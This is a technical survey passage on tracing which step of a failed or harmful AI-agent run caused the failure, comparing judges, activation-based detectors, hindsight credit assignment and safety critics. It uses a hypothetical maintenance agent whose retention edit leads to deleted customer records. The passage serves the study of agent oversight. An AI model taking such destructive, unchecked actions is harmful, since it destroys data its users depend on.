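A failed run usually contains several errors. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that were not the labelled cause, the agent later repaired 62%. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% remained but had no effect.

The method therefore follows each error through the run:

1. It looks for steps that conflict with the task, the history, feedback from the environment or the agent's own reasoning. It must quote both the mistaken statement and whatever that statement contradicts, or it discards the finding.
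2. It groups findings that violate the same constraint or fact, and checks whether the agent later corrected the error.
3. It keeps errors that left a lasting effect, such as an irreversible change, or that used up more than half of the run before the agent corrected them.
4. A language model picks the cause from this shortlist.

Across seven test sets, this method found the labelled step in 34.1% of runs on average, compared with 31.3% for the best of seven models given a single prompt. On coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, it found the step in 24.4%, compared with 17.4% for the best single prompts. The annotators also agreed less on these runs than on shorter customer-service runs.

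Requiring a quotable contradiction can make the method miss the step that caused a delayed harm. If the user had asked the maintenance agent to keep 30 days of records, the edit at step 6 would contradict the request, and the method could quote both. But if only the script's source code connected the setting to the customer records, and the agent never opened that code, nothing in the transcript would contradict the edit. The method could then discard step 6 before it considered the deletion.

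Explicit rules can supply the missing contradiction. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which turns tool specifications and company policies into executable checks, logs each violation, and looks for the first step from which the run could not recover. A check that retention never falls below 30 days would flag the edit immediately. Microsoft reports a 23.6% improvement over prompting on 115 hand-labelled failures. In the *TRAJDEBUG* comparison, however, AgentRx averaged 23.1%, lower than five of the seven models given a single prompt.

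### Finding the step without step labels

Labelling a step takes an expert's time, while a final check can automatically detect that a run failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed SOAP to learn from failed runs whose causal steps are unknown. An open-weight model processes each run, and SOAP averages the model's activations over the text of each step. It then finds the main directions in which these averages vary. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so a suitable band of these directions describes ordinary behaviour. A step that projects only weakly onto the band gets a high error score, $S$.

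This score tends to favour steps that come too late. After a wrong action, the agent may see error messages and retry repeatedly, and those steps look stranger than the mistake that led to them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. To correct for it, they measure how much attention the model pays to each earlier step when it reads a later one, and use that attention to pass part of the later step's score back:

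$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma \, \frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t} S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is the share of step $t$'s attention that goes to step $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the score passes back.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.6, the edit at step 6 has a score of 2, the script call at step 34 has a score of 3, and every other step has a score of 1. If nearly all the later attention to the edit comes from step 34, the edit's new score is 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. The new score for the script call is 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6, so the method names the edit. But the script reads the retention setting from the server, so the agent can run it without referring to the edit. If attention to the edit comes equally from all later steps, its new score is only about 2.6, and the method names the script call.

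Passing scores back raised accuracy on the short Who&When runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the long runs, where a cause can be much further from its effects, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 34.5%. The method also depends partly on labels, because the researchers used labelled runs to choose the band, the value of $\gamma$ and other settings.

The choice of reference runs also matters. If they all came from the maintenance job, 18 of every 22 failures would contain the edit, and it could look like a normal part of the work. OAT, another method without step labels, learns only from successful runs and looks for departures from them. Only 2 of every 78 safe maintenance episodes contain the edit, so the edit should stand out more. But in the comparison by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, OAT found only 16.7% of the labelled steps on the short runs and 10.1% on the long ones.

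#### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use a by-product of reinforcement learning. Developers commonly limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

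$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\beta},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Under these assumptions, we can compute an action's advantage from how much training changed its probability. Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. They compute it for each token, combine the token scores within each step, and identify the step with the lowest score as the error. The method needs two versions of a model but no labels or extra training. On the long Who&When runs, it performed almost as well as AgenTracer.

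The advantage in this formula refers to the reward used in the earlier training. Suppose this training rewarded freeing disk space without checking for lost records, and raised the probability of the edit from 0.1 to 0.2. The log-ratio is then log 2, or +0.69, and the method counts the edit as progress. The harmful habits a developer most needs to find may be the ones that earlier training encouraged.

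The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum and that the developer has the right reference model. Oh and colleagues tested the second assumption by using the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 Sokoban puzzles. This method found a successful attempt for every puzzle when they used the true reference, but beat a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points when they substituted an earlier base model.

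### What a high score can hide

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with a label, and a method can score well without analyzing the failure. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that ignore the content of the run. On three sets of customer-service runs, always naming the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Their own method, which uses the agent's activations, matched it 31%, 53% and 12% of the time.

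Choosing the last step did so well because of how the researchers defined the labels. In most of these failures, the agent gave up and passed the customer to a human. No action had made the task impossible, so the label went to the point where the agent gave up. To find out how often a failure had a real decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures from a larger collection. They looked for the first change after which the correct list of actions could no longer produce the right final state, and found one in only 66 cases (11%). On 38 failures from the original sets with a step confirmed this way, the best position rule scored 44.2%, close to the 42.5% expected from random guessing.

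The 67–96% range applies only to these three sets, although Canale and Soulis cite it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. On the long Who&When runs, naming the last step is right 12% of the time. Position still matters in Who&When, however, since always naming the second step on the short runs scores 26.0%, slightly above the best result in the original paper. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best position rule. Six of the ten published Who&When results they checked beat that rule by more than chance would explain, including those of RAFFLES and AgenTracer on the short runs.

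Some low scores reflect a disagreement about definitions. Telling one judge that abandoned tasks are labeled at the step where the agent gives up raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Without that instruction, the judge tended to name an earlier step.

A preference for late steps would be especially damaging for delayed harms. In the maintenance episode, the last step is step 40, six steps after the deletion, and the most conspicuous late step is the script call the user requested. A judge tuned on abandoned tasks could score well in testing and still never identify step 6. Replay labels of the kind Naagarajan and Streif used would mark the edit at step 6, because once the setting is 0, even the correct list of actions deletes the records, since it includes running the script.

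#### Cues left by injected errors

Labeling takes less work if researchers inject an error at a known step, let the agent continue, and record that step as the cause. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that this can leave traces that reveal the injected step. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, includes 311 runs of an agent in a text game. In all but one, the log contains the agent's reasoning up to the injected error and none after it. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore gives the right answer in 99.7% of these runs.

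Xu and Gao fine-tuned four judges on these labels. All four scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with relevant text, leaving the error where it was. The fine-tuned judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither trained on the labels, fell by at most 9 points.

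Another test set, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A simple word-based classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%, but the overall score hides a large difference:

| Kind of failure | Classifier that reads one turn | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |

A developer training a tracer for delayed harms might well inject edits like the one at step 6, because natural examples are rare. The tracer could then learn to recognise injected text instead of dangerous settings. Testing it on harms that nobody planted would reveal the problem.

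### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

Canale and Soulis's benchmark scores judges without using labels. A judge reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. Its score is the repair gain described earlier, which is the agent's success rate over five continuations with the replacement minus its rate in a control arm with the original action put back.

The runs come from a simulated online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock corrections. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again, which left 62 failures. They told the judge that the run had failed but not why, and they removed or shortened free text in the replacement action so the judge couldn't use it to advise the agent.

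When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent completed the task 27.7% of the time. Without a control arm, they could have credited those recoveries to a judge that changed nothing useful. With the control subtracted, random steps scored −0.6 percentage points.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order means little. The amount of reasoning could matter as much as the choice of model, since Haiku's score rose to +47.4 when it could reason for longer.

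Always naming the last step was a poor strategy here. When Canale and Soulis let GPT-6.1 Sol choose any replacement, but only for the final step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. When judges chose the final step freely, the repair worked 90% of the time, usually because the agent had left out one last action.

#### One run, four different diagnoses

In one of the failures, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued a series of refunds, the last of them €2.66 at step 42, and sent the customer an email at step 43. The final check found that the email was missing or incomplete but raised no objection to the refunds. The 13 judges proposed four kinds of repair:

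| Step and replacement | Judges | Successes after the replacement | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |

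The judge that chose step 42 was only one step away from the majority's choice, but it replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. The control at step 42 did fairly well, probably because the agent then wrote the email from scratch and sometimes got it right. The two lookups at step 34 also show that naming a useful step isn't enough, because the score also depends on the replacement.

#### Agreement between judges

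Canale and Soulis tested whether a developer could take a majority vote among judges instead of running replays. For each model, they used the step most often chosen by the other models as the label. Across the 13 models, agreement with that label had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with the ability to repair runs. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often, on 87% of runs, but came eighth in repair.

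A majority still provides some evidence. Diagnoses that chose the majority's step gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for the others. But individual diagnoses vary a lot. When GPT-6 Luna judged the same runs again, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score for a given run changed by 21 points on average. Training would use these individual diagnoses, so their variation would affect it even if the judge's average score were stable.

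Seeing how the run ended may also help a judge. In a second test, five models monitored runs as they unfolded and could replace one irreversible action, with no information about whether the run would fail. On the same failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's gain was 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it had the complete transcript. Three other models tested both ways showed no significant difference.

A good repair score doesn't establish that the judge found the origin of the failure, as the earlier comparison of steps 6 and 34 showed. But the protocol suggests a way to combine reading with replay. A judge proposes a few steps, and replay measures the effect of each. Testing one proposal takes ten continuations, while the earlier bisection search on coding agents needed 331 per failure.

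### From failed tasks to safety harms

The tests in this section cover failed tasks and mistaken business actions, such as wrong answers, broken code, abandoned requests and incorrect refunds. A safety harm can occur even when the agent does everything the user asked. In the maintenance episode, the script ran as requested, so a judge looking for the reason the task failed might find nothing wrong. The judge would need to know which harm to explain, and these tests do not measure how well it would then identify the causal step.

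The refund tests come closest, because in some of those failures the agent took actions it should not have taken. Canale and Soulis break down the average repair score by what the final check found. The judges gained about 69 points on average in 20 runs where the only faults were missing refunds or missing or incomplete emails. They gained 31.5 in six runs where the only fault was issuing unwarranted refunds, and 3.1 in two where the agent also cancelled orders wrongly. These groups are small and the pattern is uneven, since eight runs that combined an unwarranted refund with an email fault averaged 64. Still, most safety harms are unwanted actions, so a judge's average over all failures may overstate how well it would handle those harms.

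The retention example is also an easy case for a reader. A capable model could probably interpret a retention period of 0 days and connect it to the deletion, even if the agent never did. It would have much less information about an obscure option in a company's own software, particularly if the transcript showed only that the command had succeeded.

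## What does hindsight credit assignment do with a harmful ending?

Hindsight credit assignment gives every action a number, whereas a judge that reads a transcript names one step. The number comes from comparing the action's probability before the ending was known with its probability given the ending. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea. In the maintenance example, the edit has a probability of 20% beforehand, but it appears in 82% of the episodes that lose the records (18 of every 22). The edit is about four times as likely given that the records are gone, which is evidence that it contributed to the loss.

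### The hindsight ratio

Let $h(a \mid s, \text{harm})$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the episode ended in harm. The hindsight ratio $\rho$ divides this by the action's ordinary probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. To see what the ratio measures, take the chance that the agent picks $a$ and the episode then ends in harm. There are two ways to write it:

$$\pi(a \mid s)\, P(\text{harm} \mid s, a) = P(\text{harm} \mid s)\, h(a \mid s, \text{harm}).$$

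Dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)\, P(\text{harm} \mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule in the form

$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{harm})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{harm} \mid s)}.$$

The ratio is therefore the chance of harm after the action divided by the chance of harm before it. For the edit, 0.82/0.20 and 0.90/0.22 are both about 4.1.

The advantage follows directly. With a penalty of 1 for harm, the expected reward is $-P(\text{harm} \mid s, a)$ after the action and $-P(\text{harm} \mid s)$ before it, so

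$$A(s,a) = -(\rho - 1)\, P(\text{harm} \mid s).$$

For the edit, this is −3.09 × 0.22 = −0.68, as before. The other actions work out as follows:

| Action | Probability beforehand | Probability given harm | Ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at step 6 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 4.09 | −0.68 |
| Leaving the setting alone at step 6 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.23 | +0.17 |
| Running the script unchecked at step 34, after the edit | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | −0.10 |
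| Listing a directory in long form | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ratio is not enough by itself. It would also be 4.09 if the edit raised the chance of harm from 0.22% to 0.90%, although the edit would then matter a hundred times less. Like the advantage, the ratio also shrinks when the action is habitual. It would be only 1.10 if the agent made the edit 90% of the time.

The identity also doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. Someone still has to estimate the 82%, and an estimate from 22 harmful episodes would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. At a harm rate of 1%, collecting 22 harmful episodes would take about 2,200 runs.

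### How the original method uses the ratio

Harutyunyan and colleagues train a classifier to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the ending. This is usually easier than modelling the environment, because there are fewer actions than states. In one version of the method, an action in an episode with total reward $Z$ gets the score

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right) Z.$$

If the ratios are exact, then in a harmful episode with the edit, the edit scores −0.76, the script call scores −0.10 and every routine step scores zero, so routine steps add no noise. In safe episodes, every step scores zero. If the agent left the setting alone and the records disappeared anyway, leaving it alone scores +3.4, whereas a uniform penalty would discourage it. Averaged over all episodes that contain each action, the edit scores 0.9 × (−0.76) = −0.68 and leaving the setting alone scores 0.05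 × 3.4 = +0.17, which are the correct advantages.

This version gives no credit to a perfect precaution, which matters for safety. It assumes that every action could have led to every ending, but a perfect precaution never leads to the harmful one. Checking the setting at step 34 always saves the records, so its advantage is +0.90. However, episodes in which the agent checks have a reward of zero, so the check's score is zero too. Training would still discourage the unchecked script call, but it would push the agent toward checking only a tenth as strongly as it should.

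Another version avoids the problem by using each episode to score every available action, including those the agent did not take:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\rho \, Z].$$

Each harmful episode contributes −4.09 to the estimate for the edit and −0.23 to the estimate for leaving the setting alone, whichever of the two the agent did. Since 22% of episodes are harmful, the averages over all episodes are −0.90 and −0.05. At step 34 the same calculation gives −1 for the unchecked script call and 0 for the check, which are the correct values. But the method needs a list of the available actions, which is easy to write for a small game but impractical for an agent that can type any command.

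One of the tests by Harutyunyan and colleagues resembles a delayed harm. The first choice decides whether the last state brings a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look the same and give random rewards. A method that conditioned on the final state worked best despite this noise, while one that conditioned on the total reward did no better than an ordinary policy gradient, because the total included the noise. The test problems were very small, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still described the approach as largely theoretical.

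#### How much of the ending to include

Conditioning on the whole final state can bring the noise back. Suppose the long form of a directory listing leaves a longer log file on the server. The final state then shows which form the agent used, so that form has a ratio of 2 and the other has a ratio of 0. In every harmful episode, the method would penalise whichever form the agent chose. These penalties cancel over many episodes, as they also do with a uniform penalty.

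Meulemans, Schug and colleagues address this in *Would I have gotten that reward?* with a family of methods called COCOA. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), COCOA reduces such spurious credit by conditioning on the rewarding event rather than the full state. For the maintenance agent, it would condition on the customer records being gone and no other details about the server.

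COCOA's credit for an action is the ratio minus one. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* finds that this credit is correctly zero for actions with no causal effect, but that it doesn't grow in proportion to an action's effect or add up to the total reward. In the example, the edit would get a credit of 3.09 and the script call 0.11. Multiplying each credit by the chance of harm just before the step recovers that step's advantage.

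### HCAPO: the model rescores its own actions

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, brought the idea to language-model agents. Their method, HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), trains no classifier. The agent's own model estimates the hindsight probabilities:

1. The agent runs a group of episodes for the same task, and each episode gets its usual GRPO advantage.
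2. For each step, HCAPO adds the final state to the prompt and computes how probable the model now finds the action it took. It averages the log-probability over the action's tokens, so that long commands are not at a disadvantage, and divides by 5, which flattens the differences.
3. It divides each step's score by the average score in the episode, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and treats it as the hindsight ratio.
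4. It multiplies the ratio by the final reward, discounted by a factor of 0.95 for each remaining step.
5. It standardises these products across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. In successful episodes, it first replaces negative values with zero, a rule the paper calls a "do-no-harm" mask.

The rescoring generated no new text and took 8.3% of training time. With Qwen2.5-7B, hindsight credit assignment raised success from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, increasing the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 1 steadily raised ALFWorld success from 72.8% to 87.0%. The agent also learned to finish WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps rather than 7.8.

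The method clearly helps on these tasks, but step 3 does not compute the hindsight ratio. That ratio compares how probable the same action is with and without knowledge of the ending. HCAPO instead compares the action with others in the same episode, so an action can score highly just because it was predictable all along.

Suppose each maintenance action is a single token. The edit has a probability of 0.20 without the ending and 0.82 with it, while each of the other 39 actions has a probability of 0.95 either way. HCAPO would give the edit a ratio of about 0.97 and the others about 1.00, so the edit would look slightly less relevant than a routine listing. The edit's true ratio is 4.09.

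HCAPO also applies the ratio only to actions the agent took, whereas the formula for $Q$ averages over all episodes. With exact ratios and a penalty of 1, the edit would average 0.9 × (−4.09) = −3.68 instead of −0.90. This keeps the actions in the right order but exaggerates the differences between them. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 keep the exaggeration small, but they also shrink the real differences.

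### Two other estimates of the ratio

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the missing comparison. It scores each action with the original prompt and again with a prompt that includes the ending, then divides the second score by the first. It then divides this ratio by the episode's average ratio and applies the same limits as HCAPO. In the single-token example, the edit's ratio of 4.09 becomes 3.80 after this division and 1.2 after the limit, while the other actions get 0.93. The edit now gets a larger value than the other actions, though the gap is much smaller than it should be.

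RELACE multiplies the discounted reward by this weight and, like GiGPO, compares the results among actions taken from matching states. On WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success was 73.8% with GiGPO, 75.8% when the weights used only the score that includes the ending, and 79.4% with the full ratio. The gain from 75.8% to 79.4% supports dividing by the original score. But RELACE used a discount factor of 0.6 and the GiGPO baseline used 0.95, so some of RELACE's lead over GiGPO may come from the difference in discount.

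*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the other side of Bayes' rule. If each action always leads to the same next state, the hindsight ratio for success is the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance from the current one. GraphHCA merges identical states from all episodes in a group into a graph and estimates these chances from how often the agent took each path and how the paths ended.

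Suppose eight maintenance episodes reach the same state before step 6. The agent makes the edit in three of them, and the records survive in only one of those. In the other five, it leaves the setting alone and the records survive. Ignoring the method's discount, the chance of success is 6/8 before the edit and 1/3 after it, a ratio of 0.44. This counts against the edit in all three episodes, including the one where the records survived. GraphHCA takes the logarithm of the ratio, standardises it among the actions taken from the same state, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. The extra computation took 0.06% of training time.

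The results for Qwen2.5-7B are:

| Method | Source of the estimate | ALFWorld | WebShop | GRPO in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Model's score for the action, with the ending | 91.4% | 73.8% | 77.6% and 66.1% |
| RELACE | Model's scores with and without the ending | 97.7% | 82.3% | 83.3% and 75.0% |
| GraphHCA | Outcomes of pooled episodes | 96.9% | 82.4% | 73.4% and 75.4% |

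In the last column, HCAPO's 73.8% on WebShop is above the GRPO result in its own paper but below the GRPO results in the other two. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from earlier work, and the two later papers repeat HCAPO's published figures, so none of the three papers ran HCAPO and GRPO side by side. HCAPO's gain on ALFWorld is larger than the differences between baselines, but its gain on WebShop may not be real.

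### When the ending is a harm

Researchers have tested hindsight methods for language-model agents on household tasks, shopping, puzzles and question answering, but apparently not on harmful endings. The definition does cover them. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio for any outcome with a positive probability, including failure, but its experiments cover only question answering. To apply the existing methods to the maintenance agent, a developer would have to change several parts designed for successful endings.

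The most basic problem is that HCAPO's reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, so multiplying by the reward gives every step of a failed episode a value of zero, whatever its hindsight ratio. Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out that this is also true of RELACE. In successful episodes, HCAPO's mask removes negative values. The hindsight scores can therefore give some steps extra credit, but they can never assign extra blame to the edit.

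A reward of −1 for harm and 0 for safety would reverse this, because the ratios would affect only the harmful episodes. Moving the zero point makes no difference under GRPO, which subtracts the group average, but in HCAPO and RELACE the zero point determines which episodes the hindsight scores can affect.

Harm and success can also occur in the same episode. If the final check counts running the clean-up script as a success, the prompt describes a successful ending and the mask prevents any step from receiving a negative hindsight score. If the job was to free disk space, the edit may look more likely given success, because deleting more records frees more space. The method could then reward the edit for the deletions that caused the harm.

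The harm needs its own score, computed from a prompt that describes the harm, and the mask must not apply to that score. Adding the penalty to the task reward doesn't work, because the hindsight scores disappear again if the two cancel out, and the episode still counts in the edit's favor if the penalty is smaller than the reward.

A discount factor of 0.95 gives the script call at step 34 about 4.2 times the weight of the edit, while the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 allow one step at most 1.5 times the weight of another. HCAPO's formula standardises separately at each step, which would remove most of this difference, but the paper's theoretical analysis uses one average for the whole episode. RELACE's factor of 0.6 would shrink a penalty 34 steps away to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. Comparing actions from the same state can restore the scale, unless the small constant that prevents division by zero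 is larger than the differences being compared.

Even on ordinary tasks, Tan and colleagues found that the model readily recognised the final useful action, such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to the preparation that made it possible. To correct this, they averaged each step's value with that of the next step. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the smaller model improved only from 87.0% to 87.2%. Averaging moves credit back by one step, so it could pass blame from the script call to step 33, but not to the edit, which is 28 steps away.

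### What the prompt would have to ask

HCAPO and RELACE take the ending from the episode's final state or observation. For the maintenance agent, the last observation might just be a message that the job has finished, so the developer would have to add the result of the final check, such as that customer records from before today are missing. If the check covers several harms, each needs its own description, since the actions that lead to lost records differ from those that leak a password.

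The wording of RELACE's hindsight prompt also matters, because it tells the model that its task is to reach the exact final observation. If the episode ended with customer records deleted, the model would score actions as if its job were to delete them. Those scores would reflect what a saboteur would do, whereas the hindsight ratio concerns what a maintenance agent did in the episodes that went wrong. A saboteur might prefer a direct delete command to changing a retention setting. A model trained to refuse destructive requests might also assign a lower probability to every action, including the retention change. A better prompt would keep the original task and state that the records later turned out to be missing.

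#### A guess about the past is not a frequency

Even with a good prompt, the model's score is a guess about how the action relates to the ending. The true 82% depends on what the agent and the server did in many episodes. Suppose a programmer changes the clean-up script to ignore the retention setting, so that only disk failures still cause losses. The edit's true ratio falls to 1, but the model's score stays the same because the model is given the same history up to step 6 and the same ending. The model can also miss a real connection, or attribute the ending to a harmless command that deletes temporary files.

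Zhang makes a similar objection to HCAPO, that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from causal contribution. Chakrabarti and Indurthi likewise say their weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution."

Their training records suggest that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, actions had an average score of 0.92 with the original prompt but 0.28 with the ending added. A calibrated predictor should, on average, predict the agent's actions better when it knows the ending. The drop probably reflects an unfamiliar prompt, a problem Tan and colleagues also acknowledge. Dividing by the episode's average removes a shift that affects all steps equally, but not one that affects some kinds of action more than others.

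A developer can check the guesses for consistency without running any new episodes. The edit's ordinary probability must equal the average of its probabilities given each ending, weighted by how often that ending occurs:

$$0.22 \times 0.82 + 0.78 \times 0.026 = 0.20.$$

The 0.026 is the share of safe episodes that contain the edit, 2 in 78. Suppose a model gave the edit a probability of 0.2 without knowing the ending, 0.6 given lost records and 0.3 given intact ones. The average of the last two, weighted by how often each ending occurs, would be 0.37 instead of 0.2, so at least one score would have to be wrong. Scores that pass this check could still be wrong in ways that are consistent with each other, so a developer would also need to compare some of them with replays.

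#### Counting harmful endings instead

GraphHCA avoids the guess because it counts outcomes. For harm, it would use each state's chance of leading to the loss of the records. In the group where three of eight episodes make the edit and two of those lose the records, this chance rises from 2/8 before the edit to 2/3 after it, a ratio of 2.67. As with GiGPO, the description of each state must include the retention setting. If no episode in the group ends in harm, every chance is zero and the ratio is undefined.

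Another difficulty is that the method assumes each action always leads to the same next state, while delayed harms may involve chance. Suppose the agent left the setting alone and the disk fails while it is listing a directory at step 20. The chance of harm jumps from 5% to 100%, so the listing gets a ratio of 20. Averaging over many episodes with the same listing would show that it was harmless, but a group of eight might contain only one such episode. Standardising within each state makes this worse, because small random differences between two routine actions can produce scores as large as those of a real cause.

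TreeHCA combines a model's guess with new runs. It measures how much each turn changes the model's probability of the correct answer, returns to the turns after which this probability fell most, and tries alternatives from there. It favours alternatives that look promising, so it gives them less weight when averaging the outcomes. Mukherjee and colleagues report higher average accuracy than every method they compared it with, across seven question-answering benchmarks and three models. For the maintenance agent, a description of the lost records could replace the correct answer, and the method would return to turns that made the loss more likely. A wrong guess would mostly waste reruns, although the weights would still depend on it.

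## Can a learned critic recognise the causal step before the harm appears?

A step-level safety critic is a model trained to score each step or partial episode for its part in a harm or for the risk of one. Unlike hindsight methods, which start from a known ending, it can score an episode that is still running. If a critic recognised the danger at step 6 of the maintenance episode, a developer could use its scores to train the agent without replays, or to block the edit on a live server. Whether a critic can recognise the danger that early depends heavily on what its training labels describe.

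### Has the harm happened, or will it?

Given a partial episode, a critic can estimate the chance that no harm has happened so far, or the chance that the episode will end without harm. In a harmful maintenance episode that contains the edit, perfect estimates would be:

| Point in the episode | Chance that no harm has happened yet | Chance of a safe ending |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 6 | 1 | 0.78 |
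| After the edit at step 6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| After each of steps 7 to 33 | 1 | 0.10 |
| After the unchecked script call at step 34 | 0 | 0 |

The blame for a step is the drop in the estimate at that step. The "has happened" estimate drops only at step 34, the script call, so that step gets all the blame. The "will happen" estimate drops by 0.68 at step 6 and by 0.10 at step 34. These two drops are the advantages with their signs reversed, so a perfect forecast would give the same scores that replay estimates by running continuations.

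Labels for "has happened" are easy to collect, since a program can look for the customer records after any step. For "will happen", the simplest method is to label every partial episode with the final result of the full episode. Two of every 20 partial episodes that end just after the edit would then be labelled "safe", but a model trained on enough of them would learn that the chance of a safe ending is 0.10. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a less noisy label for ordinary text responses, which is the share of several sampled completions of a partial response that a judge finds unsafe. For agents, sampling completions would again require the computation needed for replay.

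Some critics forecast only a set distance ahead. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), the target for horizon $h$ is the safety label of the action $h-1$ steps later. At step 6, only a horizon of 29 would target the script call at step 34. A critic with a horizon of 5 could correctly predict that the action at step 10 would be safe and still miss the danger.

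A high risk score doesn't identify the cause either. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a critic to rank a walking robot's states by future danger. States in the top tenth had 6.88 times the overall rate of collisions within the next two seconds. This ranking helps in choosing which situations the robot should practise. But in the maintenance episode, all 28 states between the edit and the script call have the same 90% risk, so only the jump in risk at step 6 distinguishes the edit from the routine steps after it.

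### From delayed rewards to learned safety costs

Safety critics that divide one verdict among many steps build on earlier work on delayed rewards. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network to read an episode step by step and predict the total reward, then credits each step with its contribution to the prediction. In the maintenance episode, a perfect prediction would fall from −0.22 to −0.90 at the edit in step 6 and to −1 at the script call in step 34, so the edit would receive −0.68 and the script call −0.10.

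When the reward delay in an artificial task increased from 10 steps to 35, the number of episodes *RUDDER* needed to learn the task rose from about 3,500 to 3,850. The number rose from about 10,900 to 50,500 for a Monte Carlo method, which averages the rewards of complete episodes, and from about 66,000 to 383,000 for Q-learning, which passes value estimates back one step at a time.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later methods that do not use the forecast. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's total, and another splits the total evenly. The total alone does not determine the split. An even split would again penalise every step equally, giving each of the 40 maintenance steps −0.025.

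The method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) learns safety costs from similar feedback. A person or program watches an episode, divides it into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Every action in the segment gets the segment's label. If an action appears in a given state $m$ times in safe segments and $n$ times in unsafe ones, the method estimates its chance of being safe in that state as $m/(m+n)$.

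The action's cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise. With enough data, the method never misses an unsafe action, but Chirra and colleagues prove that it also assigns a cost of 1 to safe actions that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Only single-step segments are guaranteed to remove this error.

Delayed harm makes the error large. Suppose a whole maintenance episode is one segment and the state includes the retention setting. The edit occurs in 18 harmful episodes for every 2 safe ones, so its estimate is 0.10 and it receives a penalty of 1. But a directory listing at step 20 with the setting at 0 occurs in the same ratio of harmful to safe episodes. All 27 routine steps after the edit would therefore receive the same penalty as the edit.

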